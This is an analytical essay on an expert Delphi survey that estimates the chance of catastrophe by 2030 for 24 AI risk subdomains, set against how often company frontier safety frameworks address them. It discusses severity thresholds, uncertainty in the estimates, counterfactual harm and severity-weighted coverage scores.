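| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
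| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several types of harm, experts rated it at the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic for its financial cost alone.

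The team also calculated an average severity for each risk. They numbered the levels of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), multiplied each number by the chance of that level, and added the results. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic, which has an average severity of 2.55.

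Experts made each estimate for two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Those practices already included many of the companies' frameworks, so the estimates for weapons and cyberattacks presumably describe the danger that remains with those frameworks in place. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team deliberately kept this description short, and acknowledges that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

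### What they expected

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. The table shows the average estimates for nine of the 24, next to how often the large developers' frameworks address each subject. Most figures come from Saeri and colleagues. The 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information come from the marketing news site PPC Land, and are less certain because the site misreported which risk the experts most often named as a top concern.

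| Subdomain | In company frameworks | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | Usually | 21.5% | 12% |
| 4.2 Weapons and cyberattacks | Usually | 21.0% | 12% |
| 6.1 Power centralization | Rarely | 18.0% | 11% |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | Usually | About 17% | 9% |
| 6.6 Environmental harm | Rarely | 17% | 12% |
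| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | Sometimes | 16.6% | 7% |
| 6.5 Governance failure | Sometimes | 14% | 5% to 10% |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | Rarely | 12.8% | 7% |
| 6.2 Inequality and unemployment | Rarely | At least 11% | 11% |

The two highest estimates are for subjects central to almost every company framework, which suggests that developers chose their priorities sensibly. But frameworks usually or sometimes address only nine of the 24 subdomains, so at least nine of the 18 risks at or above 10% are ones they rarely address.

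With pragmatic mitigations, no risk fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%, including three that frameworks rarely address. The estimate for competitive dynamics fell by about ten percentage points, while the one for environmental harm fell by only five. Experts may have thought environmental harm was harder to reduce, but Saeri and colleagues can't tell whether that explains differences like this.

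The average severity scores are less useful for judging frameworks written for catastrophes, because an average can be high when moderately bad outcomes are very likely. False information averaged 3.44 and dangerous capabilities 3.49, although the experts thought dangerous capabilities much more likely to cause a catastrophe.

The experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most, this time from the whole list. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (27% of experts), followed by power centralization (24%). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared understanding of the world (3.2) tied at 22%, although none of the six large developers' frameworks in the earlier comparison covers the latter.

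### A million deaths or $100 billion

The two best-known thresholds for a catastrophe, one in deaths and one in dollars, differ greatly in severity. US safety regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. By that measure, a million deaths equals a loss of more than $10 trillion, at least a hundred times the financial threshold.

Fairly ordinary harms can add up to $100 billion in five years. One expert, commenting on false information, wrote that scams in Australia alone already cost about $10 billion a year, and doubted that anyone could keep worldwide losses from AI misinformation below $100 billion over five years. PPC Land quotes another expert who imagined 200 graphic designers each losing a year's pay of $50,000, and would count their losses even if AI benefited society overall. By the same reasoning, if two million workers each lost that much, the total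 would be $100 billion, which would be a catastrophe.

Saeri and colleagues knew the financial threshold was a problem. They had first set it at $10 billion, but people who tried out the survey thought that too low, partly because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. Raising it left a gap in the scale, so a $50 billion loss falls between "severe" and "catastrophic". The team also accepts that the catastrophic outcomes for different types of harm may not be equally bad.

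OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The death threshold is much lower than the survey's catastrophic level, while the financial threshold is higher. The outcomes below are invented.

| Outcome | Level in the Delphi study | Severe harm under OpenAI's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| An engineered virus kills 20,000 people | Severe | Yes |
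| AI-assisted scams cost $120 billion over five years | Catastrophic | Probably not |
| AI surveillance ends privacy worldwide, with no deaths and little financial loss | Catastrophic | No |

The survey therefore can't show how likely each risk is to meet OpenAI's definition. The 21.0% estimate for weapons and cyberattacks doesn't count a virus that kills 20,000 people, so it would probably be higher under OpenAI's definition. The estimates for inequality, fraud and privacy might well be lower, because more of the outcomes the survey counts as catastrophic for those risks would involve moderate financial losses or damage to rights. The ranking would then probably look more like the companies' own lists.

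The estimates for omitted risks are still relevant. Most people would consider a worldwide loss of privacy or the permanent end of democracy a catastrophe, even if it didn't fit a definition based on deaths and financial losses.

### How far to trust the percentages

The percentages are averages of the experts' beliefs, and nobody has checked them against a record of past AI catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. People who volunteer for such a survey may also be unusually worried, especially about the risks they study.

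The count of 18 risks is uncertain. The team calculated a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 18.1% for false information, so a different group of experts could easily have put it below 10%. Slightly different descriptions of the five levels could also have moved other risks above or below that threshold. The interval for weapons and cyberattacks, 15.1% to 27.5%, is wide but well above 10%.

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower numbers. Saeri and colleagues report estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities in their own study. Much of the gap probably comes from how catastrophe is defined, since one tournament required 800 million deaths. The type of participant may matter too. Earlier research found that superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions, often gave extreme outcomes much lower probabilities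 than specialists did. The team used specialists anyway because comparing 24 technical risks takes knowledge that most forecasters lack.

Saeri and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, within a factor of ten. They cite a question on Metaculus about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That threshold is close to OpenAI's, so asking the same question about each subdomain would be a better test of what companies leave out.

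The researchers also argue that many risk management systems would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and cite American dam safety guidelines. This comparison seems too strong, because engineers can check their estimates against records of floods and failed dams, while the experts had no comparable history for AI. Slattery was more modest when Burnham interviewed him for *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, presenting the results as a guide to what deserves attention now, not as a prediction.

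The survey couldn't measure AI welfare (7.5) properly because none of its ten areas of harm included harm to AI systems. Saeri and colleagues told experts to adjust the human and civil rights scale, but many found this difficult, and some ratings reflected confusion about the question. The team left the results out of the main charts and warned against taking the low ratings as evidence that the subject is unimportant.

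The estimates also date from late 2025, before Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. TechTarget notes that this model reportedly finds and exploits software flaws at unprecedented speed, so a new survey might produce a higher estimate for cyberattacks.

### Would the harm happen without AI?

Some of the harm that experts attributed to AI might have happened anyway. Vasco Grilo, a reader of the forum post announcing the results (*[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Slattery, 2026), asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk, not just AI. If they would barely change, Grilo suggested, AI may not have increased the danger, and people may associate it with every risk because it is becoming part of almost everything.

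An expert in the study raised a similar question about unequal performance across groups (1.3). Some formulas for estimating kidney function overestimate it in certain patients, who may then miss out on a transplant and die. Working out how many of those deaths the formula caused requires knowing what would have happened without it. The obvious alternative is an expensive blood test, which the same patients' insurance may not cover.

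In the survey, experts rated the harm "from" each risk without being told whether to subtract what would have happened anyway. Some comments suggest that they included very broad harms. One expert, explaining a rating for the loss of a shared reality, mentioned damage from the war in Ukraine, trade wars and disagreements during the COVID-19 pandemic. AI may have made some of these worse, but it clearly didn't cause all the damage.

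Companies deal with this problem in their frameworks through conditions such as OpenAI's "net new" criterion. The experts' estimates are therefore not directly comparable with the companies' lists. A social harm might be large in total and still fail the criterion because AI adds only a little to it.

The objection is weaker for environmental harm, because data centres' electricity use is easier to trace than AI's effect on trust in government. PPC Land cites an International Energy Agency projection that this electricity use will more than double by 2030. But someone still has to separate AI's share from everything else data centres do and work out how much damage the extra emissions cause.

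### Who should deal with the omitted risks

The experts also rated how responsible seven groups are for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI had a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all 24 risks, and so did the governments, regulators and standards bodies that govern AI. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable.

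This weakens the argument that a developer can leave most social harms to others, but it doesn't show that the developer's frontier safety framework is the right place to handle them. A company could address privacy through its data policy, for example, or emissions through its electricity contracts.

The rating also combined whether a group ought to act, whether it has the skills and resources to do so, and how much it contributes to the harm. For example, a developer may contribute to unemployment by selling a model that replaces office workers, but it can't rewrite employment law or run a national retraining programme. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a single rating hides such differences.

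Some experts disagreed with the ratings. One compared general-purpose AI to a knife, arguing that if the law blamed manufacturers for every stabbing, they would make only blunt knives and attackers would use clubs instead. Another argued that the organisation that builds a model into a product has the most control over privacy, because it decides which data to collect and how long to keep it.

Saeri and colleagues doubt that technical safeguards can solve the problems behind power centralization and inequality, and think these are matters for competition policy, labour protections and other public rules. They don't conclude that companies should be left to handle the remaining risks voluntarily, since any developer that slows down for safety bears the burden while everybody shares the benefit. This suggests that a developer could use its framework to set thresholds for weapons and dangerous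 capabilities, and for social risks publish what it knows about its own contribution and name the body it thinks should act.

Governments may not be ready to handle the risks that companies leave out. TechTarget argues that policymakers respond quickly to cybersecurity and other national security threats but much more slowly to job losses and concentrated power. If so, public policy has some of the same gaps as company frameworks, and a company can't assume that someone else will prioritize the risks it omits.

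### Coverage weighted by severity

The experts' estimates can also weight a coverage score, so that a subdomain with a 20% chance of catastrophe counts twice as much as one with 10%. The paper's text and tables, together with PPC Land's figure for environmental harm, give usable business-as-usual estimates for eight subdomains. The charts show the rest, but the published totals are enough to calculate a range for the score.

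The eight known estimates add up to about 138 points. Of the other 16 subdomains, ten must be between 10% and 21%, because 18 in total reached 10% and the second-highest estimate, for weapons and cyberattacks, was 21.0%. The remaining six must be between 5% and 10%. The total for all 24 is therefore between about 268 and 408 points.

Coggins and colleagues found planned evaluation in OpenAI's framework for three subdomains (4.2, 6.5 and 7.2). These subdomains have weights of 21.0, 14 and 21.5, which total 56.5. OpenAI's weighted score is therefore between 14% (56.5 ÷ 408) and 21% (56.5 ÷ 268). The other ranges below use the same method.

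| What is counted | Share of the 24 subdomains | Share of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, planned evaluation | 12.5% | 14% to 21% |
| OpenAI, planned evaluation or research | 25% | 24% to 40% |
| Subdomains that large developers usually address | 17% | 16% to 29% |
| Subdomains that large developers rarely address | 62.5% | 44% to 72% |

Weighting by severity raises OpenAI's score for planned evaluation, as expected for a company that concentrates on the risks experts consider most dangerous. But even in the case most favourable to the companies, 44% of the weight falls on subdomains that their frameworks rarely address. Leaving out AI welfare, which the survey couldn't measure properly, would change this share by no more than two percentage points in either the most or the least favourable case. Readers can calculate exact shares from the team's public data.

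Neither these shares nor the totals are probabilities. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warn against combining the estimates into one figure. The risks overlap, and one disaster could count under several of them, so they can't be combined as if they were independent. Treating 18 risks as independent, each with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸).

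The weighted scores also depend on the choice of scenario. With pragmatic mitigations, the estimates range only from about 5% to 12%, so no subdomain could have much more than twice the weight of another, and the scores would be closer to a simple count.

According to MIT Sloan, the MIT team plans to make a similar comparison next, using the public documents of influential AI developers and large companies to see whether their responses are in proportion to the experts' concern. Because the team will look beyond frontier safety frameworks, a company could get credit for handling a risk that it covers only in other documents.

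### Weighting by reported incidents

Another option is to weight subdomains by harm already reported. The MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts reports by kind of risk, cause, type and severity of harm, and the developer allegedly involved. It covered more than 1,400 incidents in June 2026, according to MIT Sloan. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (2026) describes a tool that shows each subdomain's incidents next to the relevant risks and governance documents.

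Incident counts avoid some of the guesswork in expert forecasts, but they can't measure the danger of something that hasn't happened yet. An AI-designed pandemic would get no weight until it occurred. Counts also give more weight to harms with an identifiable victim and date, such as a deepfake scam, than to gradual ones such as rising emissions. Replacing the experts' weights with incident counts would therefore probably lower the score of a framework that mainly covers pathogens and raise the score of one that covers fraud and discrimination.

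A simple count would also give an offensive chatbot reply the same weight as a fatal accident. Weighting by the Tracker's severity labels could correct for this, though a few very serious cases might then determine most of the score.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative advises users to keep reported incidents separate from predicted risks, but incidents could still help test part of the experts' forecasts. By 2030, researchers should be able to compare how often each kind of risk caused "substantial" harm, such as 1 to 99 casualties, with what the experts expected. If the experts were far too pessimistic about harm on that scale, their estimates for catastrophes would deserve less weight.
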